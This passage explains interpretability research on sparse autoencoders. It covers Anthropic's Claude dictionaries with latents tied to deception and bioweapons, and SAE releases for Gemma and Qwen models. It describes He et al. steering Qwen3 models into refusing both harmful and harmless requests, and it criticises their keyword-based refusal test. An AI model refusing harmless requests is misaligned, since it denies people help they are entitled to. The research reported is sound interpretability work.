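In 2024, Anthropic presented its Claude dictionaries as early research. It found latents related to deception, insecure code and biological weapons, but said it had not shown that any of them were useful for safety in practice. It also warned that a latent for a dangerous topic doesn't mean the model has dangerous goals, because the model may need the same concept to refuse a harmful request.

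More recent releases, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen team's Qwen-Scope, mainly provide SAEs as tools for other researchers. A separate collection, described by He and colleagues at Alibaba, is for Qwen3 models. It covers every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one.

He et al. demonstrate their SAEs by making the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Using one example of a harmful request and a refusal, they ranked the latents that fired on the refusal by how often and how strongly they fired. They report that some of these latents can steer the models towards refusing. Their test counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it would also count an answer in which the model apologised and then complied.
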